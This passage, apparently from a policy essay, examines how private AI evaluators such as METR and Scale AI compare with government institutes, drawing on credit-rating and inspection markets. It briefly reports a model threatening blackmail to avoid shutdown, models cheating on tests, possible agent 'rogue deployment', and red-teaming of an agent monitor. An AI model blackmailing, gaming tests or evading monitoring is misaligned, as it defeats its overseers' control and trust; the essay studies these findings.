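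Scale AI tested about 30 frontier models on the questions. Accuracy was generally about 50%, and the best model reached roughly 67%. The models' severity ratings for the questions were very different from the experts'. The models usually answered a question even when they had identified a possible harmful use. The researchers expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

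These results give the public new information about how models handle ambiguous requests, because earlier chemistry tests focused on openly harmful ones. They provide less information about uplift, although Scale AI's research lead named it as one of the aims, because a model that answers two-thirds of the questions correctly doesn't necessarily enable a novice to make anything.

DualChem also appeared while CAISI had stopped publishing model assessments, so a private partner can evidently release results from joint work even then. It is unclear whether anyone in government had to approve the release, or whether officials saw a benchmark as less sensitive than a report on one American model. Scale AI has kept the questions private, so outsiders have to trust its scores.

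It's also hard to say how much of DualChem counts as private entry, which makes it difficult to use in comparing what private and government evaluators each add. Scale AI brought experience in building tests to the partnership, and CAISI brought knowledge of the risks. CAISI might not have built the test alone on its small budget, and Scale AI might not have chosen chemistry.

### Staying on developers' good side

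Even well-funded evaluators depend on developers for access to unreleased models. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some testers were getting days with a model instead of weeks. They often shared a single connection and soon hit its request limit, so they couldn't finish large tests before release.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers get short testing periods and limited connections because companies choose whether to give them access. As a result, he said, "you have to stay on their good side." Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power.

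METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and its free use of AI products encourage it to stay on good terms with developers. It also works in a shared research centre that hosts some of the developers' staff, and some of its own people have close personal relationships with staff at AI companies. METR could use its donations to pay for models already on sale, but it can't buy access to unreleased ones.

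Each of the four companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* could withdraw without public disclosure at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. The companies could also redact or anonymise that information, and they received a draft a week before publication. METR admitted that it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

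Most careful writers would drop a weak and marginal claim, whoever it concerned. The lack of comparisons is a bigger loss because METR was one of very few outsiders able to make them. A company's silent withdrawal could have hidden even more. If one company had withdrawn after a bad result, readers would have seen a report on three companies and had no reason to ask about a fourth.

METR's later record is evidence against the strongest version of this worry, that criticism ends access. METR criticised Anthropic's risk report in May 2026, yet Anthropic let it test Claude Opus 5.5 before release in September and gave it extensive internal data for the November review. In June, METR caught an OpenAI model cheating. OpenAI later let a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spend three weeks attacking its system for monitoring internal AI agents. They found several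 new vulnerabilities, and METR announced the findings in October.

But METR is the best-known evaluator, so a developer that shut it out would attract attention. A smaller organisation has less of that protection. The record also contains only the reports that evaluators managed to publish, so readers can't tell from it how many claims evaluators softened or tests they never proposed.

Developers can also discourage informal contact with evaluators. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account and told CNBC that the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. An evaluator may learn less from frightened staff even if its formal access stays the same.

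### Do alarming results pay better?

Leicht argues that attention pushes evaluators towards dramatic findings about what models can do, because frightening new capabilities do well in the media and online. Developers can benefit too, because a warning that a model is good at hacking also advertises its skill. They can therefore promote such findings in their system cards or give more access to the evaluators who produce them. Leicht wrote when OpenAI's o1 was new, before much of the field's present growth.

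He thinks this leads to too little work on propensity, meaning what a model is likely to do rather than what it can do. A headline that a model "could" deceive its users is almost as striking if the model did so in 1% of trials as in 50%. So evaluators gain little publicity from measuring the rate carefully, even though policymakers need to know it.

A well-known 2025 case supports part of this argument. Researchers at Anthropic gave models access to a fictional user's emails, which revealed an affair and a plan to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. The story made headlines and reached Congress, but Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* points out that most coverage failed to stress how hard the researchers had worked to produce the blackmail, closing off the model's other options one by one. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, defended the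 approach as a way to educate people about the risks.

AISI criticised this kind of research in July 2025 for relying on anecdotes, often lacking control conditions and inviting exaggerated interpretations. The blackmail study is weak evidence about private evaluators because a developer's own researchers ran it, but it suggests that anyone who publishes on AI risk faces this temptation.

Reports that found little are a better test of Leicht's argument. In 2025 METR published a randomised trial in which experienced programmers worked on their own open-source projects, with AI tools allowed for some tasks and not for others. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, according to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), although the programmers believed that the tools had made them faster. This finding doesn't help AI developers' sales, and it makes rapid AI progress look less alarming. METR's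 appeal to donors, *Why donate?*, nonetheless cites the trial alongside its time-horizon research.

So METR was willing to publish a deflationary result and evidently thought that donors would value it. But the result was also surprising, which helped it attract attention. A test that finds roughly what everyone expected is less likely to spread. METR also did not treat the result as final. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that METR is changing the method, partly because programmers now run AI agents on several tasks at once, which makes the time spent on each task harder to interpret.

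METR's larger reports have also mixed alarming and reassuring conclusions. The *Frontier Risk Report* concluded that AI agents inside the four companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents couldn't have made such a deployment highly robust against the companies' efforts to stop it. Secure AI Now's advocacy newsletter covered the report under the headline *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, which left out the reassuring conclusion, and called on Congress to make outside evaluation mandatory.

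Evaluators can help others write accurate headlines by publishing their own short summaries. METR (2025) reasoned that if it didn't summarize its findings briefly, people with less knowledge and less care would do so instead. So it tries to provide the most accurate version it can at every length, from one sentence to the full report.

Sceptical evaluators also have preferences about what they find. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a preprint that tested claims about AI doing its own research. The preprint's team had publicly doubted that AI would soon be able to improve itself, and they conceded that they knew of no unbiased way to run such tests. Because they published these doubts, readers can take them into account.

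On balance, Leicht's argument better explains which results spread widely than which results evaluators publish. METR has released deflationary findings, so at least one large evaluator will. But nobody has a list of the tests evaluators decided not to run, so METR's record can't establish whether they choose their subjects with publicity in mind.

### Why a private evaluator invests too little

Even an evaluator free of all these pressures might produce too little information, because most of the benefit goes to other people. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, set out this argument formally. They treat a benchmark score as a noisy signal of a model's quality:

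s = q + ξ + ε/B

Here, s is the score, q is the model's true quality, and ξ is systematic bias, for example from test questions that leaked into the training data. ε is random noise, and B is the benchmark's validity. Noise matters less as B rises, and doubling B cuts the variance from noise to a quarter.

A test's validity declines over time, because a question distinguishes between the best models only if it is close to the limit of what they can do. Once every leading model answers it correctly, evaluators have to write harder questions, which fewer people are able to do.

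Someone has to pay for this work, but regulators, businesses and researchers can all use a published score without paying. The benchmark has a total value V to society, and its producer captures a share α of that value, where α is between 0 and 1. Society gains most if the producer keeps investing until the last unit of investment adds as much value as it costs. The producer stops sooner, when α times the added value equals the cost.

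An example with invented numbers illustrates the gap. Suppose that investing an amount I creates social value V = 200√I and costs 10I. One more unit of investment adds about 100/√I in value. Setting this equal to the unit cost of 10 gives √I = 10, so the best investment for society is I = 100.

Suppose the producer captures 30% of the value, so α = 0.3. Its own gain from each added unit of investment is then 30/√I, which equals the unit cost of 10 when √I = 3, so it invests 9. At the ideal investment of 100, the benchmark is worth 2,000 and costs 1,000, a net gain to society of 1,000. At 9, it is worth 600 and costs 90, a net gain of 510. Society still gets about half of the possible gain from 9% of the ideal investment, because the first units of investment add the most value.

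The exact size of the gap depends on the invented curve. Esposito and Zhang prove only that private investment falls short whenever α is below 1 and the usual assumptions about diminishing returns and rising costs hold. An evaluator can raise α by charging for its results, as Vals AI does, but people who don't pay may learn less.

Their model also allows for capture, in which developers try to influence which tasks a benchmark includes. The more a score affects sales or regulation, the more a developer gains from tasks that suit its AI system. A market could therefore have too few independent tests, along with too many that flatter developers' systems.

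### Can donors close the gap?

The way donors give matters as much as the amount. In the same illustration, a donor who pays a commercial producer for the first 9 units of investment changes nothing, because the producer would have bought those units anyway and has no reason to buy more. To reach 100 units this way, the donor would have to pay for all of them, at a cost of 1,000. If the donor instead pays 70% of the cost of each unit, the producer's cost per unit falls from 10 to 3. The producer then chooses to invest in 100 units, and the donor spends only 700.

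Unlike a producer that counts only its own share of the benefit, a nonprofit such as METR also has reason to invest for the benefit of others, because its stated mission is to publish evidence. It would keep investing until it ran out of money, staff or access. Donations can therefore reduce underinvestment more at METR than at a profit-seeking company, at least in the subjects METR covers.

Nobody has estimated V for real evaluations, so we can't say whether $71 million is enough. But the costs are rising. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that his company had been asked for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models would have to find serious software flaws that nobody had published. To build it responsibly, he would need to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.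 A hundred flaws would cost $5 million to $10 million, or 7% to 14% of what METR raised in six months.

Esposito and Zhang provide some evidence that difficult questions are expensive to write. They used data from micro1, a company that recruits experts for AI training and testing, on the pay of more than 1,000 professionals. The premium over usual pay was about 28 percentage points higher for people who did the most difficult quarter of the tasks than for those who did the easiest quarter. Micro1 makes money by supplying such experts, so it has an interest in the claim that they are scarce.

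A new test may not last long either. The security company Armadin said its AI agents surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*. One large donation can pay for a good benchmark, but someone has to pay for its replacement, possibly within months.

Donors also fund some subjects more than others. METR's new money will mostly support research into autonomous AI and loss of control, which its donors care about. SecureBio's biology tests and Scale AI's chemistry questions need separate funding. A subject without a donor, customer or government sponsor may get no independent test.

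## What happens to information when a new assessor enters a market?

More money for private evaluators would pay for more tests but wouldn't necessarily leave readers better informed. Economists have studied new assessors in other markets where buyers can't judge a product for themselves, such as bonds and insurance. Some entrants made the existing assessors more informative, while others may have made them more lenient.

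### Why a monopolist may reveal very little

*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) analyses a certifier that learns how good each seller's product is and then decides how much to tell buyers. The paper shows that a certifier without competitors may earn the most by revealing only whether a product meets a minimum standard, and that it can still keep a large share of the gains from trade.

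For example, suppose that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 100, and that buyers pay whatever quality they expect. The certifier gives every product the same certificate. Buyers expect a certified product to be of average quality, 50, and assume that a seller without a certificate has the worst product, worth 0. Every seller will therefore pay up to 50 for the certificate, so the certifier can earn 50 per seller even though buyers learn nothing.

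If the certifier publishes exact scores instead, the most profitable fee is 25. Only sellers with quality above 50 pay it, and buyers value uncertified products at their average quality, 25. A seller of quality 50 ends up with 25 whether or not it pays the fee. The certifier earns 25 from half of the sellers, or 12.5 per seller on average, a quarter of what it earned by revealing nothing.

A second certifier can break this arrangement. A seller of quality 90 gets a price of only 50 under the common certificate, so it would pay the second certifier to publish its real score. Once the best sellers leave, the average quality of the rest falls, so the next best have a reason to leave too. Lizzeri showed that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything they know about quality.

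The argument depends on the strong assumptions that the certifier observes quality perfectly and that buyers are risk-neutral, meaning they pay as much for a product of uncertain quality as for one that is certain to be average. *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market* (Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, 2012) drops the assumption about buyers. If buyers dislike uncertainty, even a monopoly certifier does better by offering several grades, and the more buyers value precision, the closer the certifier comes to full disclosure. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) lets sellers choose how good to make their products. A single certifier then improves buyers' information, though it may reveal anything from a partial, noisy signal to everything it knows.

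Competition in Lizzeri's model also drives the certifier's fee to zero. AI evaluators couldn't survive on that, because they have to pay for staff and computing. Doherty and colleagues point out that when it is costly to find out how good a product is, competition may leave assessors knowing less, even if they publish more of what they know.

Vague certificates are common in practice. According to *Coarse Grades*, certifiers that award pass/fail labels, such as Underwriters Laboratory, typically keep the exact test results confidential. The voluntary Energy Star label on American home products shows only that a product met a standard, whereas the mandatory EnergyGuide label on large appliances gives the expected energy use and cost. OpenAI's "High" rating for dangerous capabilities is similarly coarse, although OpenAI awards it to its own models. The rating alone doesn't show whether a model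 barely reached the threshold or far exceeded it.

### How honest tests can mislead

Lizzeri's certifier decides what to publish, but a developer that commissions several tests may be able to choose which results to publish. Skreta and Veldkamp studied this problem for credit ratings, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay, in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*. In their model, the seller of a bond or other asset sees several ratings and discloses only the most favourable. The published ratings are therefore too favourable on average, even though each agency's estimate is unbiased.

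A seller's incentive to shop around for ratings depends on how far the agencies disagree. They rate simple assets similarly, so shopping around gains the seller little. Their ratings of complex assets vary more, and the best rating is likely to be more favourable when there are more agencies. Sellers started paying for ratings in the 1970s, but bias appeared much later. Skreta and Veldkamp argued that it appeared because assets had become more complex.

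The same thing could happen with tests of how dangerous an AI model is. Suppose the model's true danger score is 50, and each evaluator's estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10. If three evaluators all publish, the average of their scores has a standard deviation of 10/√3, or about 5.8. If the developer releases only the lowest score, readers see 41.5 on average.

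| Evaluators commissioned | Standard deviation of the average, if all publish | Average score readers see, if only the lowest comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 44.4 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 41.5 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 38.4 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 34.6 |

Adding evaluators helps readers if all of them publish, but misleads readers if the developer can pick which one does. Suppose a score below 45 would reassure a regulator, and a single evaluator would wrongly give such a score 31% of the time. With three evaluators, the lowest score would be below 45 about 67% of the time, but the average would be below 45 only 19% of the time.

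A reader who knows that the developer commissioned three tests and released the lowest score can add 8.5 to correct for the selection. The corrected score has a standard deviation of about 7.5, so it is more accurate than a single test but less accurate than the average of three. Readers would have no reason to make this correction if they didn't know about the other two tests, so publishing the number of tests would help even if some results had to stay confidential.

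Real evaluators' errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because many evaluators use similar tasks or software, including Inspect, the tool that AISI provides for free. If the errors in the example had a correlation of 0.5, the average of three scores would have a standard deviation of 8.2, and adding more evaluators could not bring it below 7.1. Selecting the lowest of three scores would also distort the result less than it would with independent errors, because that score would average 44.0. Evaluators who work alike therefore give a developer a narrower range of scores to choose from, but they also correct fewer of each other's mistakes.

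Frontier models resemble Skreta and Veldkamp's complex assets, since defensible methods can produce very different results. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how it counted cheating. If three evaluators had each used a different rule, a developer that could choose among their reports could have presented the model as typical or exceptional.

One remedy is for investors to order the ratings. Skreta and Veldkamp found that this would reduce the bias but could make the market for information collapse. Rating agencies once charged the people who used their ratings. According to Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, the agencies switched to charging borrowers in the early 1970s, just as cheap photocopying was spreading. Photocopies made it easy for investors to share ratings with others who had not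 paid. AI evaluators that sell results face the same free-riding, which is one reason the private sector underinvests in benchmarks.

### Standard & Poor's and the insurers

For decades the A.M. Best Company had an effective monopoly on rating the financial strength of American insurers. Standard & Poor's (S&P), which already rated corporate bonds, entered the market in the late 1980s, after a liability insurance crisis drew criticism of A.M. Best. S&P gave full ratings to 25 property and liability insurers in 1992 and to over 250 by the end of the decade.

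Doherty and colleagues compared the two agencies' standards using data from 1989 to 2000. To measure financial health independently of both agencies, they estimated each insurer's chance of insolvency within a year from insurers' accounts and a record of company failures. From 1989 to 1998, this chance was 56% lower for the average insurer that requested an S&P rating than for the average insurer with an A.M. Best rating. Yet the two agencies gave very similar ratings on average, so S&P evidently had a stricter standard for the same grade. Among insurers with both ratings, the agencies agreed on 57.7%, while S&P gave the lower rating to 38.3% and the higher one to only 4.0%.

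Insurers were willing to pay for a stricter rating from S&P because A.M. Best's grades were broad. A company near the top of a grade looked no safer to customers than one near the bottom, and an S&P rating helped it stand out. Doherty and colleagues found that insurers were most likely to request one if they were safer than the median insurer in their A.M. Best grade. Demand for a second rating was also higher among large insurers and those selling mainly to businesses, probably because they were harder to assess and their customers cared more about how safe they were.

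In 1992, A.M. Best split its A+ and B+ grades in two, which gave its own customers a way to stand out. Companies in the new A++ grade had an average 0.18% chance of insolvency within a year, compared with 0.27% for those in A+, a difference that the old grade had hidden. Doherty and colleagues interpret the split as a response to S&P but concede that the evidence is not conclusive by itself. A.M. Best's critics could also have prompted the split, and there was no similar market without a new entrant for comparison.

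S&P had also tried rating insurers without their consent. From 1991 it published ratings based only on public data, though none was higher than BBB until late 1994. Insurance buyers learned little about individual companies from these ratings, but the ratings did advertise S&P as an alternative to A.M. Best. An AI evaluator that tests only released models can become known in a similar way, but it may be unable to answer the hardest questions.

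### An outsider that investors pay

The Egan-Jones Rating Company charges investors for its credit ratings, while S&P charges the companies it rates. *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating* (Xia, 2014) compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones began covering it. According to the CFA Institute's digest of the same title (2014), the data covered 588 companies from July 1999 to the end of 2011.

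S&P's ratings became three times more responsive to changes in credit risk, which Xia measured as the estimated probability that a borrower would fail to repay. Investors also reacted more strongly in the three days around an S&P downgrade, which suggests that the downgrades contained more new information. Upgrades had no statistically significant effect. S&P seems to have responded only where Egan-Jones's rating was lower than its own, so it was not simply copying the newcomer. The most likely explanation is that S&P feared looking slow to spot trouble.

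Egan-Jones didn't choose companies at random, and it may have started covering some just as their risk became more interesting to investors. Xia ran three further checks on whether the coverage caused the change, but a study of this kind can't rule out every other explanation.

The companies may also have become more open. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* used the different dates on which Egan-Jones started covering companies and found that managers volunteered more bad news after coverage began. The effect was larger where managers had more reason to hide bad news and where agencies like S&P tended to inflate the companies' ratings. If AI developers respond in the same way, a private evaluator also adds to public information by leading developers to publish what they expect it to find out anyway.

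Egan-Jones's influence does not seem to have come from better ratings. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) found that S&P's corporate bond ratings were stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones's. Fitch, which like S&P charges the companies it rates, was less strict than Egan-Jones and no more accurate. An entrant can therefore make a more accurate incumbent try harder, if someone notices when the two disagree.

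Investors' money can also distort ratings. According to Oxford Law Blogs' *Conflict of Interest in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (2022), Egan-Jones gave more favourable ratings to bonds with higher yields, especially the types insurers usually buy. American insurance regulators use its ratings to decide how much capital insurers must hold against their investments, so an insurer may want a high-yielding bond to have a good rating even if the bond is risky. Businesses that buy AI products could similarly want good evaluations of risky products if a regulator or insurer asked them for proof of safety.

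### When competition may encourage leniency

Moody's and S&P dominated American corporate bond ratings until Fitch became a serious competitor. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than a tenth of the ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Becker and Milbourn used differences in Fitch's growth across industries to study how Moody's and S&P responded.

They found that the older agencies' ratings rose where Fitch's share grew. A 14-percentage-point increase in its share (one standard deviation) was associated with a one-step upgrade for about one company in five. When they compared each company with itself over time and controlled for its finances, the estimate fell to about one in nine, and the evidence was weaker.

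The ratings also became worse at predicting default. Bonds and companies rated BBB- or higher are "investment grade", and those rated lower are "speculative grade". In one analysis, speculative-grade companies were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as investment-grade ones when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when its share was high.

Becker and Milbourn attribute this mainly to reputation. An agency that gives a borrower a higher rating than it deserves pleases a customer now but risks losing future business if investors stop trusting it. If a competitor will take part of that future business anyway, the agency has less reason to protect its reputation. Ratings shopping is a less likely explanation, because Moody's and S&P rate almost all public corporate bonds in the United States, whether or not the borrower wants them to.

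The result is disputed because Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where something else was pushing ratings up. Becker and Milbourn tried to rule this out, partly by predicting Fitch's later growth from its 1995 market share alone. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings. It is therefore uncertain whether competition from Fitch lowered standards, and neither paper provides evidence that it raised them.

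Vehicle inspections give a clearer warning. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million emissions tests from more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors passed a higher share of vehicles and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Areas with many facilities may differ in other ways that affect pass rates, but the loss of customers suggests that facilities had a reason to be lenient. Drivers want to pass, and most of the harm from a dirty exhaust falls on other people.

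Bennett and colleagues argue that the temptation to be lenient is stronger where businesses can't compete freely on price. A lenient inspection is then one of the few other ways they can attract customers. If a government licensed AI evaluators and fixed their fees, it would have to make sure they didn't compete by being lenient.

Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*, describe how an inspector can manipulate the result by testing a borderline vehicle repeatedly until it passes, or by testing a cleaner vehicle in its place. An AI evaluator could likewise repeat a test and report only the best run, or a developer could submit a safer version than the one it later sells. Even an honest evaluator could miss that substitution if it can't check the final version, and AISI couldn't check the final version of GPT-5.5.

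### Changing the auditor's incentives in Gujarat

A regulator can also change the terms on which existing assessors work. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment that changed how auditors were assigned and paid, to give them a reason to report accurately.

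Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true emissions were typically higher. The new terms made the auditors more truthful, and they falsely reported a much smaller share of plants as compliant. This better information also led the plants to cut their pollution.

The experiment is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the studies of ratings and vehicle tests, because the researchers introduced the change themselves and compared plants with and without it. But it did not test entry, and it changed assignment and payment together, so we can't tell how much either would achieve alone. It also took place where a legal limit existed and someone could measure the real emissions. AI has no equally simple measure of danger, so an evaluator with good incentives could still be wrong.

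### Why the results differ

The effect of a new assessor seems to depend on who pays it, who chooses it and whether anyone discovers its mistakes.

| Market | Who pays | Who chooses the assessor | How mistakes come to light | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer ratings | The insurer | The insurer decides whether to buy another rating | Some insurers fail | S&P set stricter standards, and A.M. Best introduced finer grades |
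| Bond ratings, Fitch | Usually the borrower | The borrower can add Fitch but can't avoid Moody's or S&P | Some borrowers default, often years later | The older agencies may have become more lenient, but the evidence conflicts |
| Bond ratings, Egan-Jones | Investors | Investors choose whose ratings to buy | Defaults, and disagreement between agencies | S&P responded more to risk |
| Vehicle emissions | The driver | The driver | A driver has little reason to report a false pass | More competition went with more passes |
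| Gujarat audits | The plant, before the reform | The plant, before the reform | Someone measures the emissions again | Auditors became more truthful |

Who pays for the ratings doesn't fully explain the results. Insurers paid S&P just as borrowers paid Fitch, but S&P succeeded by being stricter. Doherty and colleagues point out that insurance went from one agency to two, while bonds went from two to three. A first competitor may therefore add more information than later ones. Becker and Milbourn similarly concluded that reputation seems to work best when competition is modest.

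The effect of a new assessor also depends on how ratings are used. Many pension funds are allowed to buy only investment-grade bonds, so a borrower just below the line will value a lenient agency. Until July 2005, a widely used bond index run by Lehman Brothers took the lower of the ratings from Moody's and S&P. It then added Fitch and took the middle of the three. If Moody's rated a bond speculative and S&P rated it investment grade, the old rule counted it as speculative, but under the new rule an investment-grade rating from Fitch would make it count as investment grade.

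Insurance also had thresholds, and many brokers would not recommend an insurer rated below A-. But no law required insurers to have a rating, and customers wanted to know which companies could pay their claims. A second rating could attract those customers only if they believed it was informative. A rule requiring AI developers to obtain one pass from any approved evaluator would create demand more like that of drivers at an emissions test.

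Investors can also punish mistakes sooner in some markets than in others. Becker and Milbourn contrast bond ratings with stock analysts' forecasts, which other researchers found improved with competition. Investment firms pay indirectly for the analysts' recommendations they use, and analysts make short-term predictions. Many bonds have 10 or 20 years to run when an agency first rates them, so an agency can enjoy the income from an inaccurate rating for years before anyone can judge it.

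### Where the comparison with AI fails

Researchers studying credit ratings could count defaults, but there is no agreed outcome to count for dangerous AI capabilities. If an evaluator reports that a model could help someone attack a power grid and no attack follows, the finding may have been wrong, the developer's safeguards may have worked, or nobody may have tried.

Evaluators who can test the same version of a model can still catch one another's mistakes, though they are better at exposing underestimates of its abilities than overestimates. If one evaluator reports that the model can't complete a task and another gets it to do so with a better harness, the first report was too low. Overestimates are harder to expose because repeated failures never prove that a model lacks an ability, since a more skilled tester might succeed.

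The AI market also has far fewer companies to assess. Xia studied 588 companies, and Becker and Milbourn had over a million individual bond ratings, but METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covered only four developers. Losing access to one of four developers would hurt an evaluator much more than losing one borrower would hurt S&P. With so few companies, researchers would also struggle to separate the effect of a new evaluator from everything else that happened at those companies.

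AI changes much faster than insurance did. S&P took about a decade to build its coverage of insurers, but developers can replace a frontier model within months. By the time outsiders learn that a test was wrong, buyers may have moved on to another model. Fast releases give an evaluator more chances to build a record, but that record is useful only if readers compare the old claims with what they later learned.

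AI evaluators also depend more on the companies they assess than credit rating agencies do. Moody's and S&P can rate a public bond without the borrower's payment, though they use a company's private information only if the company pays. An AI evaluator can't test a model before its release without the developer's permission, so the developer can stop a new evaluator from contradicting an existing one when a correction would be most useful.

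Finally, the incumbent in pre-release testing for national security is a government body, CAISI. A.M. Best had a commercial reason to offer finer grades because it could lose customers to S&P. CAISI sells nothing and keeps its powers and budget even if a private evaluator produces a better report. Lizzeri's monopolist hides information to earn higher fees, but CAISI stays silent for political or security reasons, which competition for customers doesn't remove.

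### Would governments withdraw or publish more?

Private entry could lead a government to do less testing. Officials might decide that donors and companies were already covering a subject and spend the money elsewhere. The original plan for CAISI's partnership with Scale AI offered one way to reduce government testing.

Such a withdrawal would reduce public information only if the government would have published its results. Suppose an institute publishes four reports a year and a private evaluator starts publishing six. If the institute then stops, the public gains a net two reports, and it may lose the ones that drew on secret intelligence. If the institute had been publishing nothing, the public gains all six. By this measure, the public would currently lose little if CAISI withdrew and more if AISI did. Ending confidential testing would still matter for safety, because developers would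 lose a chance to fix problems before release.

Private reports could push a government to publish its own findings. S&P's response to Egan-Jones suggests that an assessor pays attention when an outsider is more critical. A legislator who reads a worrying private report can ask what the government found, and officials have less reason to keep a finding secret once someone else has published it. A government might also publish to correct a private report it thought was wrong. However, a government institute may respond less than S&P did, because S&P feared for its reputation among investors, and an institute that keeps its results secret has no public record for a critic to contradict.

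Other fields show that private and government-run testing can both last. Pierce and Snyder surveyed American states with vehicle emissions testing and found that 27 licensed several private firms, while 11 ran their own facilities. Only one state used both. States may have outsourced testing because private firms were available, or firms may have entered the market because states had decided to outsource. A survey taken at one moment can't show which happened.

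Public and private assessors work side by side in insurance. Basten and Kartasheva (2025), in *Who monitors climate risk of financial institutions?*, found that A.M. Best assessed insurers' exposure to natural catastrophes more adequately than American regulators' capital standards did, and gave insurers a lasting incentive to manage that risk better. The regulators kept their own standards, so a stricter private assessor doesn't necessarily cause the state to withdraw. But we can't tell from this whether the regulators would have written better standards without A.M. Best.

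No one has tested either effect for AI. CAISI stopped publishing while the private field was growing, but nothing suggests that officials ordered this because private evaluators could take over. In Britain, AISI worked with METR at the start and still built a large programme of its own, which is evidence against the idea that private testing always drives out public testing. A better test would follow several subjects, such as hacking and biology, and record whether government reports on each became more or less common after private evaluators started covering it. Even that comparison might not give a clear answer for years, because there are only two main institutes and policy changes affect every subject at once.

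## What have private evaluators added to the public record?

Developers run most of the tests they cite in their system cards. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the evaluations cited in 75 public system cards to the organisations that ran them and to those organisations' funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations in the data. Everyone else, including government institutes, ran about 166, or roughly two per card.

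The same few outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help to evaluate. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders supports much of the field, and researchers found that funding is significantly more concentrated than chance alone would produce. Evaluators with the same funder may choose similar subjects even if they disagree, so a card that names several outside evaluators may offer less variety than it seems to.

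The study covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, and a count of citations in system cards omits what evaluators publish elsewhere. For example, METR publishes its reviews of developers' risk reports on its own website, and Vals AI publishes its own rankings. The Belfer Center's pool of 449 evaluation reports suggests that a lot of work is not cited in system cards.

A citation may also give readers very little information. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview says in one sentence that METR and Epoch AI tested the model before release and that Anthropic took their findings into account. It then presents test results without attributing them to any tester. A researcher could count these as two outside evaluations, even though readers can't learn from the card what either organisation found.

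### Bias, privacy and other social impacts

Outsiders seem to add more on the social effects of AI. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) used a standard scheme to score published evaluations on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the labour behind training data and content moderation. They collected 186 reports that developers issued with their models. For outside evidence, they searched for peer-reviewed papers from 2024 onwards and for leaderboards, which are public rankings of models. The final version of the paper counts 248 third-party sources.

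Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and had declined on environmental impact and bias. Outside evaluators covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously.

The search method probably overstates how much outsiders cover compared with developers. Reuel and colleagues searched for outside papers by subject, so a paper had to cover at least one of the seven subjects to enter the sample. A developer's release report could count even if it covered none of them. Many of the outsiders were academics rather than evaluation companies or nonprofits. The researchers excluded joint reports by AISI, METR and Apollo Research, another private evaluator, because these mostly concern other subjects, such as biosecurity. The study is therefore good evidence that outsiders fill gaps left by developers, but it doesn't show whether specialist evaluators do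 the same for dangerous capabilities.

Outside evaluators also can't fill every gap, because only a developer can report with authority where its training data came from, who moderated the content, what the model cost and what infrastructure it used. Interviews showed that developers give these disclosures low priority unless they help win customers or satisfy a rule. New evaluators wouldn't fill these gaps unless they could examine a company's internal records.

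### What each tester published about Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is a good case for comparing sources because very few outsiders could test it. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but gave only selected partners access, largely because of its hacking capabilities. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that more than 40 companies and organisations had access.

Anthropic published its system card on the day of the announcement, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* followed. METR had tested an early version for a limited period in March, and The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reported the result in May. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined the hacking scores that others had published.

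No CAISI result for the model is publicly known, although an Anthropic official told Axios in April that the company had briefed the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, on the model's capabilities.

| Who tested or analysed it | Published | Capability | Main result | Known without private evaluators? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (developer) | 7 April 2026 | Hacking | 100% on 35 Cybench challenges, and 83% on CyberGym | Yes |
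| AISI (government) | After 7 April 2026 | Hacking | Completed a simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts | Yes |
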